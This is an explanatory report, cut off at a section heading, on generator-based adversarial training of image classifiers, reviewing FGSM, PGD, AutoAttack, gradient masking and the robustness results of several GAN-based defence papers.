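# GAN-based adversarial training for attention models and transformers

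## What are adversarial training, GANs and attention models?

Adversarial training is a method of making a machine-learning model resistant to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to cause a mistake. The developer alters training examples in this way and trains the model to give the right answer on them. A fixed algorithm usually makes the alterations. In generator-based adversarial training, a second neural network, the generator, learns to make alterations that cause mistakes, while the first network learns to give the right answer despite them. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which also train two networks against each other. Researchers have tried generator-based training mostly on convolutional networks, the older standard design for recognising images. Attention models, most notably the transformers used in current language models and many image classifiers,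 process their input differently, and researchers have tested the method on them far less.

### Adversarial examples and budgets

Most of this research concerns image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that the classifier mislabels even though it is very close to one the classifier labels correctly. For example, an attacker might take a photograph of a ship and add a perturbation, an image-sized grid of small positive and negative numbers. The classifier then returns "truck", although a person still sees a ship.

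Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to how close to linear these networks are. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by a tiny amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still moves by only ε. A picture in CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072.

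An attacker with no limits could replace the image with a picture of a truck, so every test sets a perturbation budget, ε, and a norm to measure it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these to run from 0 to 1, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels. A red value of 120 could become anything from 112 to 128. Papers often write this budget as 0.031.

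The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, so an attacker with a fixed L2 budget must trade the size of each change against the number of values changed. With an L2 budget of 128/255 on a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can change one value by 128 levels or all 3,072 by about 2.3 levels each. An L∞ perturbation that uses its full 8/255 everywhere has an L2 length of about 443/255. Budgets in different norms therefore can't be compared directly, and a robustness figure means very little unless the norm is stated.

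Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's architecture, its weights and any defence around it. A black-box attacker knows only part of this or none of it. One black-box method is to send the classifier many queries and observe its outputs. Another is the transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a substitute model and then applies it to the target. Transfer can work because models with different architectures and training data often misclassify the same adversarial example.

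### FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack

White-box attacks mostly follow the gradient. Ordinary training computes how the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, depends on the weights, and then changes the weights to lower it. An attacker leaves the weights θ alone, computes how the loss L depends on the input x with true label y, and changes the input to raise it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced, does this in one step:

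x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry and keeps only its direction, so every input value moves by exactly ε. This is the worst possible perturbation within an L∞ budget for a linear model, but for a deep network it is an approximation, often not a very good one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step on a smaller scale:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

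Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the budget whenever a step leaves it. The attack often starts from a random point within the budget. PGD-10 means ten steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. They acknowledged that their experiments did not prove this, because isolated points with far higher loss could still exist.

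Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attributed other PGD failures to the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient approaches zero when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on the right class. Their replacement, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and has no settings for the evaluator to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy and one with a loss unaffected by rescaling the classifier's outputs. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack uses no gradients and queries the classifier up to 5,000 times per image.

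Two figures measure a classifier's performance in such tests. Clean accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. Under AutoAttack, an image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. When Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than originally claimed for nearly all of them, and for 13 it fell by more than 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and it has become the standard test. By 2022 the RobustBench leaderboard listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

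Many of the inflated claims came from gradient masking, in which a model looks robust only because its gradients mislead the attack. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients were zero at almost every input value, so PGD had almost no gradient to follow. Dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant restored the gradients without changing any of its decisions, and the apparent robustness dropped.

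Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one year of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on some form of gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other in part. They also listed signs of masking. One is a weaker attack outperforming a stronger one, such as FGSM beating PGD or a black-box attack beating a white-box one. Another is an attack with an unlimited perturbation budget that still does not succeed every time. These checks also apply to a classifier trained against a generator, because it may have learned to defeat that generator and little else.

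### Adversarial training as a minimax problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker takes one image x with label y and looks for the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. In the outer problem, the trainer chooses the weights θ that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data (the E). If a classifier reached a loss near zero here, no perturbation within the budget could fool it. In practice, nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer uses an attack to approximate the solution. The classifier then learns to resist the perturbations that attack finds, which may be much weaker than the worst case.

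An early experiment by Goodfellow et al. shows why adversarial training uses attacks rather than random noise. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples after ordinary training. Adding random noise of the same maximum size to the training images left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%. When noise changes thousands of input values at random, the effects on the network's output mostly cancel out, whereas the changes in an adversarial perturbation are chosen so that their effects add up.

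That test used only FGSM, which is a weak attack. Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD instead and reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box PGD attack. The result held up when Athalye and colleagues tested the defence. They found no sign of masking and measured 47% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 0.031, where several other defences fell to 0%.

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the classifier. Training against PGD-10 takes about eleven such rounds per batch, compared with one for ordinary training. A trained generator can produce a perturbation in a single forward pass of its own, which accounts for much of the interest in generators.

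### GANs, and three jobs for a generator

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GAN to produce new data that resemble a training set. A generator G turns a random vector z into, for example, an image. A discriminator D estimates the probability that an image came from the training set rather than the generator. The two play a minimax game in which D is trained to maximize E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] and G is trained to minimize it. In theory, the game ends when the generator reproduces the distribution of the training data and the discriminator's best estimate is ½ for every image. The user then keeps the generator and usually discards the discriminator.

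Defences against adversarial examples have used generators in three different ways, and a paper with "GAN" and "defence" in its title could be about any of them.

In the form of adversarial training this report covers, the generator outputs perturbations instead of pictures and is trained to raise a classifier's loss. The classifier takes the discriminator's place, and many papers call it the discriminator, but it sorts images into classes, not into real and fake. *Generative Adversarial Trainer* (Lee, Han and Lee, 2017) uses a gradient-fed generator, which takes the classifier's gradient as input. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) mainly uses an image-only generator, which receives the image but no gradient. In both cases the classifier runs alone after training, with no extra computation.

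A GAN's generator can serve as a purifier, which tries to remove adversarial perturbations from each image before it reaches the classifier. Defense-GAN (2018) replaces the input with the closest image that a GAN trained on clean data can produce. Researchers still publish purifiers. *Reconstructing images with attention generative adversarial network against adversarial attacks* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a GAN to rebuild the image without the perturbation, though "attention" in the title describes the GAN, not the classifier. *Leveraging Generalizability of Image-to-Image Translation for Enhanced Adversarial Defense* (2025) extends earlier purifiers to a wider range of attacks. A purifier can be added to an existing classifier, but the classifier itself remains as vulnerable as before, and a white-box attacker can treat the two as a single network. If the purifier has no usable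 gradient, the attacker can run it as usual in the forward pass and treat it as the identity function in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 55% on MNIST, an easy dataset, and argued that its underlying principle offers no protection.

**The generator as a source of extra images.** An ordinary image generator can enlarge the training set, and a conventional attack such as PGD then perturbs both the new and the original images. Croce and Hein mention generating additional training data among the variations that have made adversarial training more effective. The generator doesn't compete with the classifier in this method, so the method's success isn't evidence that a generator makes a good attacker.

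### Attention and the vision transformer

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens: word pieces in text, patches of the image in vision. Each token is a vector, and attention is the operation by which tokens exchange information. From every token the network computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector in its own right. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in the sequence, which gives one score per token. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the result is the average of all the values under those weights. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, is

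Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key. The weights are not fixed after training. The network computes them afresh from each input, so a perturbation can alter both what the tokens contain and how the network mixes them.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer to images with few changes. ViT cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches with sides of P pixels. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with P = 16 yields 196 patches of 768 numbers each, and a CIFAR-10 image with P = 4 yields 64 patches of 48 numbers each. A learned linear map turns each patch into a token, and the network adds information about the patch's position. The network also uses a class token, which belongs to no patch. This token gathers information from the others as they pass through the layers, and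 the classifier uses it to make its prediction.

A convolutional network makes stronger assumptions about images than a ViT does. It slides small filters across the image, so each unit in an early layer depends only on a small neighbourhood, and it uses the same filter weights at every position, so a shifted object produces a shifted response. It combines information from distant parts of the image only after many layers, whereas in a ViT any patch can influence any other from the first layer. A ViT still favours neighbourhoods to some extent, because each patch groups nearby pixels into one token. But Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) found in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* that transformers perform well even when every pixel is its own token, though this requires much more computation. The two designs can also be combined, since a ViT can take its tokens from the output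 of a convolutional network.

A ViT needs more training data than a convolutional network because it has fewer built-in assumptions. *Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) recounts that early ViTs scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of the same size on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images. They matched or surpassed those networks after pre-training on larger datasets. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so a ViT trained on it from random weights is at a disadvantage even without adversarial attacks, and any comparison with a convolutional network has to account for this.

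### Where the question came from

Zhao, Alwidian and Mahmoud (2023) compared four kinds of input for generators used as training opponents for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They presented the paper, *Evaluation of GAN Architectures for Adversarial Robustness of Convolution Classifier*, at the AAAI conference's workshop on AI safety (SafeAI) that February. The generators were convolutional, as was the classifier, a shallow network in the style of VGG, which stacks small filters. The best results, around 45% under PGD at 8/255, encouraged the researchers, who hoped to extend the framework to other kinds of model, such as "attention-based models". They also named text recognition, malware detection and reinforcement learning as possible uses.

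Zhao, Mahmoud and Alwidian published a longer journal version, *Evaluation of GAN-Based Model for Adversarial Training* (2023), on 1 March, a little over two weeks after the workshop. They again trained only convolutional classifiers. Their plans for future work include larger models, several norms at once, and time series and tabular data, but no longer include attention models.

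## How does a generator train a robust classifier?

A generator learns to produce perturbations for all images, whereas an attack such as PGD starts a new search for each training image. The generator trains alongside the classifier, so each network adapts to changes in the other. The classifier only learns to resist perturbations that the generator produces, and versions of the method differ mainly in how they help the generator produce strong ones.

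### The objective

Wang and Yu wrote the game as a single formula, in which θ stands for the classifier's weights and φ for the weights of the generator G:

min over θ, max over φ of Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + ε·G(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The first sum is the classifier's loss on the clean training images. The second is its loss on the same images after the generator has perturbed them, weighted relative to the clean loss by λ, which Wang and Yu set to 1. The classifier is trained to lower both sums, while the generator is trained only to raise the second because it can't affect the first.

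The generator has to keep learning because a classifier can easily adapt to a fixed attack. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, demonstrated this on MNIST by computing FGSM examples on an ordinary classifier and retraining it on a mixture of these and clean images. The retrained classifier mislabelled only 1.0% of the old FGSM examples, but 43.5% of new ones computed from its updated weights. After 80 rounds of attack and retraining, a new FGSM attack still caused an 11.7% error rate. Hamm and Mehra then trained an attack network and a classifier together, two years before Wang and Yu, who believed they were the first to study such joint training.

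### One training step

Wang and Yu start both networks from random weights. At each step, they pass a batch of 64 images through the generator, which returns a grid of numbers for each image. The generator's last layer applies tanh, which keeps these numbers between −1 and 1. Multiplying them by ε gives a perturbation within the L∞ budget. Without this limit, the generator could raise the loss just by making larger changes. Clipping the output would also enforce the budget, but a clipped value has a gradient of zero, so the generator could not learn from it. The gradient of tanh never reaches zero, although it falls to about 0.08 when the output reaches 0.96.

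Next, Wang and Yu hold the classifier fixed and take five gradient steps on φ, all on the same batch, to raise the loss. When they updated both networks at the same rate, the classifier tended to improve faster than the generator. Training could then settle where no small change to φ seemed to help, although more generator steps would have produced a stronger attack. Repeating the steps on one batch lets the generator adapt to those particular images. PGD also takes repeated steps on the same images, but it adjusts a separate perturbation for each one, whereas these steps adjust weights that all images share. On MNIST, Wang and Yu found that more generator training made the classifier more robust, so they took 25 generator steps for each classifier update.

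The classifier then takes one step. If F is the whole objective above, the classifier minimizes

F + (γ/2) · ‖∇φ F‖²

with γ set to 0.01. The added term, the gradient regulariser, is large when a small change to φ would change the loss a lot. Without it, a classifier update that lowers the loss may leave the generator in a position to raise it again at once, and the two networks can zigzag for a long time. The gradient is zero at any equilibrium of the game, so the regulariser does not change where the equilibria are.

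The problem appears in a simple game where one player chooses a number a to minimize the product ab, and the other chooses b to maximize it. The equilibrium is a = b = 0. But *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the players start at a = 1 and b = 0 and take very small gradient steps, they circle the equilibrium and never reach it. Wang and Yu's regulariser would fix this. The derivative of ab with respect to b is a, so the first player would minimize ab + (γ/2)a². The extra term pulls a towards zero at every step, so the players spiral in to the equilibrium.

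Hamm and Mehra arrived at nearly the same regulariser by asking how the classifier should change if it takes the attacker's next gradient step into account. On MNIST, they trained classifiers with and without the regulariser, then trained a new attack network against each. At a perturbation budget of 0.4 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the error rate was 36.4% with the regulariser and 89.7% without it. At budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, however, the error rates were almost the same, and the classifiers also performed similarly on CIFAR-10. The evidence that the regulariser improves robustness therefore comes mostly from large perturbations of handwritten digits.

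### Why the game minimizes a lower bound

Take any classifier and any generator that stays within the budget. For a given image xᵢ, the generator's perturbation is one of those that a per-input attacker could have chosen, so it cannot cause more loss than the worst of them:

L(θ, xᵢ + ε·G(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

This is true for every image, so it is also true for the sum over images. It is true for every choice of φ as well, including the one that causes the most loss:

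max over φ of Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ + ε·G(xᵢ), yᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The right side of the inequality is the true robust loss, which adversarial training ideally minimizes. There, the attacker picks a separate perturbation for each image, while on the left it picks one set of generator weights for all images. Adding the clean loss to both sides doesn't affect the inequality, so Wang and Yu's game minimizes a lower bound on the loss it is meant to reduce. If the generator causes a high loss, the classifier is vulnerable, but a low loss may mean either that the classifier is robust or that the generator is weak.

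The amortisation gap is the loss from the worst-case perturbation for each input minus the loss from the shared generator's perturbation. "Amortisation" refers to how training one generator spreads the work of finding perturbations across all the images.

A toy example with two images, A and B, shows how the gap can mislead training. Suppose the attacker can only brighten or darken a whole image, and the trainer has to choose between two classifiers, P and Q, with these losses:

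| | A brightened | A darkened | B brightened | B darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier P | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Classifier Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A per-input attacker brightens A and darkens B, which causes a total loss of 8 on P. The same attacker can cause a loss of only 6 on Q, so Q is more robust. Now suppose the generator can only make the same change to every image. It causes a loss of 4 on P, whichever change it makes, and a loss of 6 on Q. The amortisation gap is 4 for P and 0 for Q. A trainer who relies on this generator will choose P, the less robust classifier. A generator that can tell A from B would close the gap by causing a loss of 8 on P, and the trainer would then choose Q.

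A real generator can tell images apart, but its attack can still be weaker than a per-input attack because it has too few weights to store a good perturbation for every image, or because it has not yet adapted to the latest classifier. Wang and Yu tested the effect of size by training generators against a fixed, undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. A narrow generator reduced the classifier's accuracy to 31%, and one with eight times as many filters reduced it to 6%, compared with 1% for PGD. A large generator with plenty of training time can therefore come close to a per-input attack, at least when the classifier is easy to fool and doesn't change.

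PGD training also minimizes a lower bound, because PGD doesn't always find the worst perturbation either, and a learned attack sometimes comes closer to it. At a budget of 0.2, Hamm and Mehra's MNIST classifier from the 80 rounds of FGSM training mislabelled 13.1% of images under a new FGSM attack, but all of them under an attack network trained against it. On CIFAR-10, however, gradient attacks were very effective against classifiers trained to resist attack networks. Hamm and Mehra concluded that there is a trade-off, because a broad class of attacks is hard to train against but a narrow one leaves the classifier open to attacks outside it.

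Wang and Yu considered the generator's limits an advantage. Because it uses the same weights for all images and has no direct access to the classifier's weights, they considered it closer to a black-box attacker, which was their main concern. But a white-box attacker has neither limit, so defending against one requires a small amortisation gap.

Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, give a reason to expect that one learned attacker can work for all images. The attacker solves a maximisation problem for each training image, and these problems share the same loss function and classifier, differing only in the image and label. The attacker also needs to do well only on this fixed set of problems. Xiong and Hsieh showed separately that stronger attacks during training are useful. When they improved PGD on MNIST by searching for a good step size at each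 step, the resulting classifier's accuracy under ordinary PGD rose from 87.33% to 88.71%.

### What the generator receives

A generator that takes only the image as input has to store everything it learns about the classifier's weak points in its own weights, and this information goes out of date whenever the classifier changes. Wang and Yu still chose image-only input for their main experiments, partly because it keeps the updates simple.

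Zhao and colleagues compared four generator inputs: the image alone, the image with random noise, the sign of the gradient, and the image with the sign of the gradient. Noise allows the generator to produce different perturbations for the same image, but it carries no information about the classifier. Wang and Yu also tried generators that receive only noise or only the class label. On CIFAR-10, a generator that receives only the label can produce just ten perturbations, one per class, yet these reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy from 92% to 11%. Wang and Yu found that classifiers trained against the different generators were about equally robust.

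A generator that receives the classifier's gradients gets new information about the classifier at every step. It could also learn to output only the sign of each gradient entry, which would make it equivalent to FGSM. With enough training, it should therefore be at least about as strong as FGSM. A generator that receives only the image has no such guarantee.

#### The gradient-fed trainer of 2017

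The generator of Lee and colleagues receives a gradient and nothing else. This is the gradient, with respect to the image, of the probability F that the classifier assigns to the correct class. The generator has eight convolutional layers and a tanh output, and it is trained to minimize

F(x + G(∇ₓF)) + c · ‖G(∇ₓF)‖²

The first term is the probability of the correct class after the perturbation. The second penalizes large perturbations. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a tanh output between −1 and 1 hardly limits the attack, and the constant c has to limit the perturbation in place of a budget. If c is too small, the generator learns to make huge changes, and if it is too large, the generator outputs zeros.

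Lee and colleagues considered this flexibility an advantage. A classifier is easier to fool on some images than on others, but FGSM uses perturbations of the same size for all of them. Without a fixed budget, however, it is unclear what size of perturbation the trained classifier should be able to resist. Wang and Yu also objected that the two networks have different objectives. The generator minimizes a probability plus a size penalty, while the classifier minimizes its cross-entropy loss on clean and perturbed images, weighted equally.

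Lee and colleagues alternate one generator step with one classifier step, and their learning rate for the generator is a thousand times smaller. They tested the method on a small convolutional classifier and averaged its accuracy on clean images over 50 runs:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.48% | 44.32% |
| Random perturbations | 77.59% | 44.43% |
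| Fast gradient attack, L∞ | 78.12% | 45.16% |
| Fast gradient attack, L2 | 77.99% | 45.67% |
| Dropout | 78.49% | 46.29% |
| Generator | 80.33% | 50.44% |
| Generator and dropout | 81.62% | 50.71% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of images as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Dropout is a standard way to reduce overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The generator improved clean accuracy by 3 and 6 percentage points over ordinary training, more than any other single method. This is unusual because adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy. The classifier was small and lacked weight decay and batch normalisation, two common techniques that can also improve accuracy on new images, so it may have had more room to improve than a modern network.

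Lee and colleagues showed that a generator can reduce overfitting, but their evidence for robustness is much weaker. They plotted accuracy against perturbation size under a one-step gradient attack, computed either on the classifier itself or on a separately trained one. Their classifier did better than one trained on fast gradient examples. But they didn't try PGD or any other multi-step attack, so their tests can't rule out gradient masking or establish that the classifier could withstand a strong attack.

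#### Adding the image, and a second step

Jiang and colleagues built three versions. The first receives only the image. The second receives the image and the gradient of the loss, so it has information about both the picture and the classifier. The third uses the same network twice, like a short recurrent network:

1. It computes a first perturbation from the image and its gradient.
2. It adds this perturbation to the image and computes a new gradient there.
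3. It computes a second perturbation from the perturbed image and the new gradient, adds it to the first and projects the total back into the budget.

The second gradient matters because a deep network isn't linear, so the gradient at the original image may point in a poor direction once the image has changed. PGD recomputes its gradient at every step for the same reason. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two steps because training the generator through a longer chain takes too much computation.

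Jiang and colleagues' image-only generator gave the classifier almost no protection against PGD, while both versions that also took the gradient as input did better than PGD training. They reported that training became very unstable without the gradient. Wang and Yu had far more success with an image-only generator, possibly because they used extra generator steps and a gradient regulariser. Jiang and colleagues also found training less stable with a faster generator that shrinks the image in its middle layers than with their main generator, which works at full image resolution throughout.

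Xiong and Hsieh made their attacker even more like PGD. It receives only the gradient and takes ten steps. It processes each pixel value separately, using the same 120 weights for all of them and a small memory of past gradients for each. An earlier convolutional attacker that they compared it with had 500,944 weights. They also removed the bias terms, the constants a network normally adds to its sums, because these would make the attacker keep changing the image even after it had reached the best perturbation and the gradient had fallen to zero. On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 classifier trained against this attacker kept at least 42.89% accuracy under all of their attacks, compared with 40.75% after PGD training. The gain is small but consistent with the idea that a better attacker trains a more robust classifier.

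#### Two generators, and the L2 norm

Zhao and colleagues train two generators together against the same classifier, hoping to get more varied perturbations and reduce overfitting. At each training step, both generators perturb the batch, and the classifier trains on the perturbed and clean images. The generators then produce new perturbations against the updated classifier and train on those. If the generators use gradients, the trainer has to compute them twice, because updating the classifier makes the first ones out of date.

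The method also needs a different output layer for L2 budgets. Tanh keeps each value of the perturbation within its own limit, but the overall L2 length can still vary. Zhao and colleagues therefore divide the generator's output by its L2 length and multiply by ε, so the network only has to find a direction. They believed this would help the generator escape regions where the gradient is masked. However, the generator can't produce a perturbation shorter than ε, even if a shorter one would cause more loss, whereas PGD can produce a perturbation of any length up to ε.

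### Rob-GAN: PGD attacks, the generator draws

Liu and Hsieh's *Rob-GAN* also combines a GAN with adversarial training, but its generator turns random noise into fake images, as in an ordinary GAN, while PGD perturbs the real images. A single network receives both and has two outputs, one for whether an image is real and one for its class. There is no amortisation gap, because PGD computes a separate perturbation for each image.

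Liu and Hsieh wanted the generator to solve another problem. They found that a classifier trained against PGD was much more robust on its training images than on new ones. A generator can supply an unlimited number of additional images, so the classifier can learn to resist attacks on more than the original training set. After the joint training, they therefore fine-tune the class output on real and fake images, both perturbed. They compared the result with PGD training on the same network. Their pixel scale runs from −1 to 1, so these budgets are half the published numbers, to match the usual scale from 0 to 1:

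| Dataset | Budget (L∞) | PGD training | Rob-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 81.45% | 81.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 69.15% | 70.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 53.74% | 57.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 23.58% | 30.25% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0 | 20.05% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.005 | 18.3% | 25.2% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.01 | 12.52% | 19.1% |
| ImageNet, 143 classes | 0.015 | 8.32% | 13.7% |

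On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy hardly changed and Rob-GAN's advantage grew with the budget, to almost 7 percentage points. This looks like a real gain in robustness, though Liu and Hsieh tested only with PGD. The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because Rob-GAN also had much higher clean accuracy. At the largest budget, both classifiers kept about 42% of their clean accuracy, so Rob-GAN may simply have produced a better classifier there. Either way, the results support only the use of a GAN for extra training images.

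### How much computation does a generator save?

The number of rounds through the classifier, each a forward and a backward pass, gives a rough measure of each method's cost. Clean and perturbed copies of a batch count as separate rounds. A backward pass that provides gradients for both networks counts once. These are the smallest numbers of rounds that each method needs for one classifier update:

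| Method | Finding perturbations and training the generator | Updating the classifier | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Wang and Yu, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Wang and Yu, MNIST | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| Lee and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Jiang and colleagues, image only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, image and gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Jiang and colleagues, two steps | 2 | 1 | 3 |
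| Zhao and colleagues, no gradient | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Zhao and colleagues, with gradient | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Xiong and Hsieh | 10 | 1 | 11 |

Jiang and colleagues' image-only version needs just one round because a single backward pass gives the gradients for both networks, which then move in opposite directions. Their gradient-fed versions need one more round for each gradient they compute. Xiong and Hsieh's attacker computes ten gradients, so it needs as many rounds as PGD-10, and its only possible advantage is a better attack.

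The count given here for Zhao and colleagues' method is based on the assumption that each generator perturbs its own copy of the batch. Zhao and colleagues themselves counted at most five backward passes per step, two to compute gradients and three to update the networks, and concluded that their method takes less computation than any attack with more than four gradient steps. But they counted each network update as one pass, however many copies of the batch it covers.

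In Wang and Yu's method, each of the five generator steps takes one round, because the loss has to pass back through the classifier to reach the generator. The classifier update takes one round for the clean images and one for the perturbed images. The gradient regulariser adds a third, in which Wang and Yu shift φ slightly and measure how the classifier's gradient changes. The total is eight rounds, three fewer than PGD-10. With a single generator step, it would be four. The MNIST version uses 25 generator steps and needs more than twice as many rounds as PGD-10.

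The table also leaves out the forward and backward passes through the generator, which PGD doesn't need and which can add a lot of training time. Based on the number of rounds, Lee and colleagues' method should take about twice as long as training on fast gradient examples, but they reported that it took three to four times as long. Jiang and colleagues' version with image and gradient needs 18% of the rounds of PGD-10, yet each epoch took 47% as long as with PGD.

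Taking fewer steps also reduces the compute PGD needs. PGD-7 needs eight rounds, the same as Wang and Yu's method on CIFAR-10, and has no generator to run or tune. Their generator is therefore worth running and tuning only if it trains a more robust classifier than PGD-7 does.

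## How robust did convolutional classifiers become?

Between 2019 and 2023, three research groups published results for convolutional classifiers trained against generators on CIFAR-10. Excluding one classifier that also used another defence, the best in each study kept 45% to 54% accuracy under PGD at an L∞ budget of about 8/255. The same papers report 41% to 60% for PGD training, so neither method is clearly better. Training against one of the generators gave the classifier no protection. None of the groups used AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracy is probably lower than they reported.

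### Image-only generators

Wang and Yu used a small version of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, and a wide version with ten times as many filters in each layer. They trained each network in three ways and tested it at 8/256, which is almost the same as 8/255:

| Network | Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Ordinary | 91.59% | 57.31% | 1.32% |
| Small | PGD | 75.30% | 47.63% | 41.16% |
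| Small | Generator | 91.08% | 72.81% | 44.28% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 94.69% | 62.36% | 1.08% |
| Wide | PGD | 83.50% | 67.92% | 60.15% |
| Wide | Generator | 91.32% | 73.77% | 49.55% |

On the small CIFAR-10 network, training with the generator gave higher accuracy than PGD training under both attacks. It barely reduced clean accuracy, whereas PGD training reduced it by 16 percentage points. Yet Wang and Yu wrote that the PGD-trained classifier had the best accuracy under PGD, which contradicts their figures for this network. Their statement fits the wide network, where PGD training led by more than 10 points, and MNIST, where the PGD-trained classifier kept 92.92% accuracy at a budget of 0.3 and the generator-trained one kept 87.09%. They also found PGD training stronger against PGD on CIFAR-100 and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

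Even the exception is uncertain. Wang and Yu also trained the small network against a narrow image-only generator, a wide image-only generator, one that received only noise and one that received only the label. These classifiers kept between 33.38% and 37.70% accuracy under PGD-10, all below the 41.16% from PGD training. The lowest result came from the wide image-only generator, which has the same architecture as the one behind the 44.28% result, so the difference of 11 points must come from the training settings or from chance. Wang and Yu didn't explain it, but they observed that step sizes and the number of iterations seemed to matter more than the generator's architecture.

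A new generator of the same design, trained against the finished classifier with its weights fixed, reduced the classifier's accuracy from 91.08% to 53.68%. The PGD-trained classifier lost only 4 points against a new generator of this kind. PGD training therefore protected better against generators than training against a generator did.

Wang and Yu's method did better against black-box attackers. Under PGD perturbations transferred from a second PGD-trained network, the generator-trained classifier kept 74.04% accuracy and the PGD-trained one kept 55.72%. With perturbations from an ordinary network, the figures were 79.48% and 74.23%. Much of that second lead comes from the generator-trained classifier's higher clean accuracy, since the attack lowered its accuracy by almost 12 points and the PGD-trained one's by about 1. The PGD-trained classifier did better when the perturbations came from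 a second generator-trained network, with 73.09% to the generator-trained classifier's 66.74%.

Jiang and colleagues had no such success with an image-only generator. Their classifier, a 34-layer wide residual network much larger than the small ResNet, reached 94.53% clean accuracy but only 0.01% under 20-step PGD at 0.031, about as vulnerable as an ordinary classifier. Zhao and colleagues' shallow VGG-style classifier had intermediate robustness. When the generator received only the image, or the image with noise, the classifier's accuracy was a little over 40% at 4/255 and between 10% and 20% at 16/255.

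### Why did one image-only generator fail?

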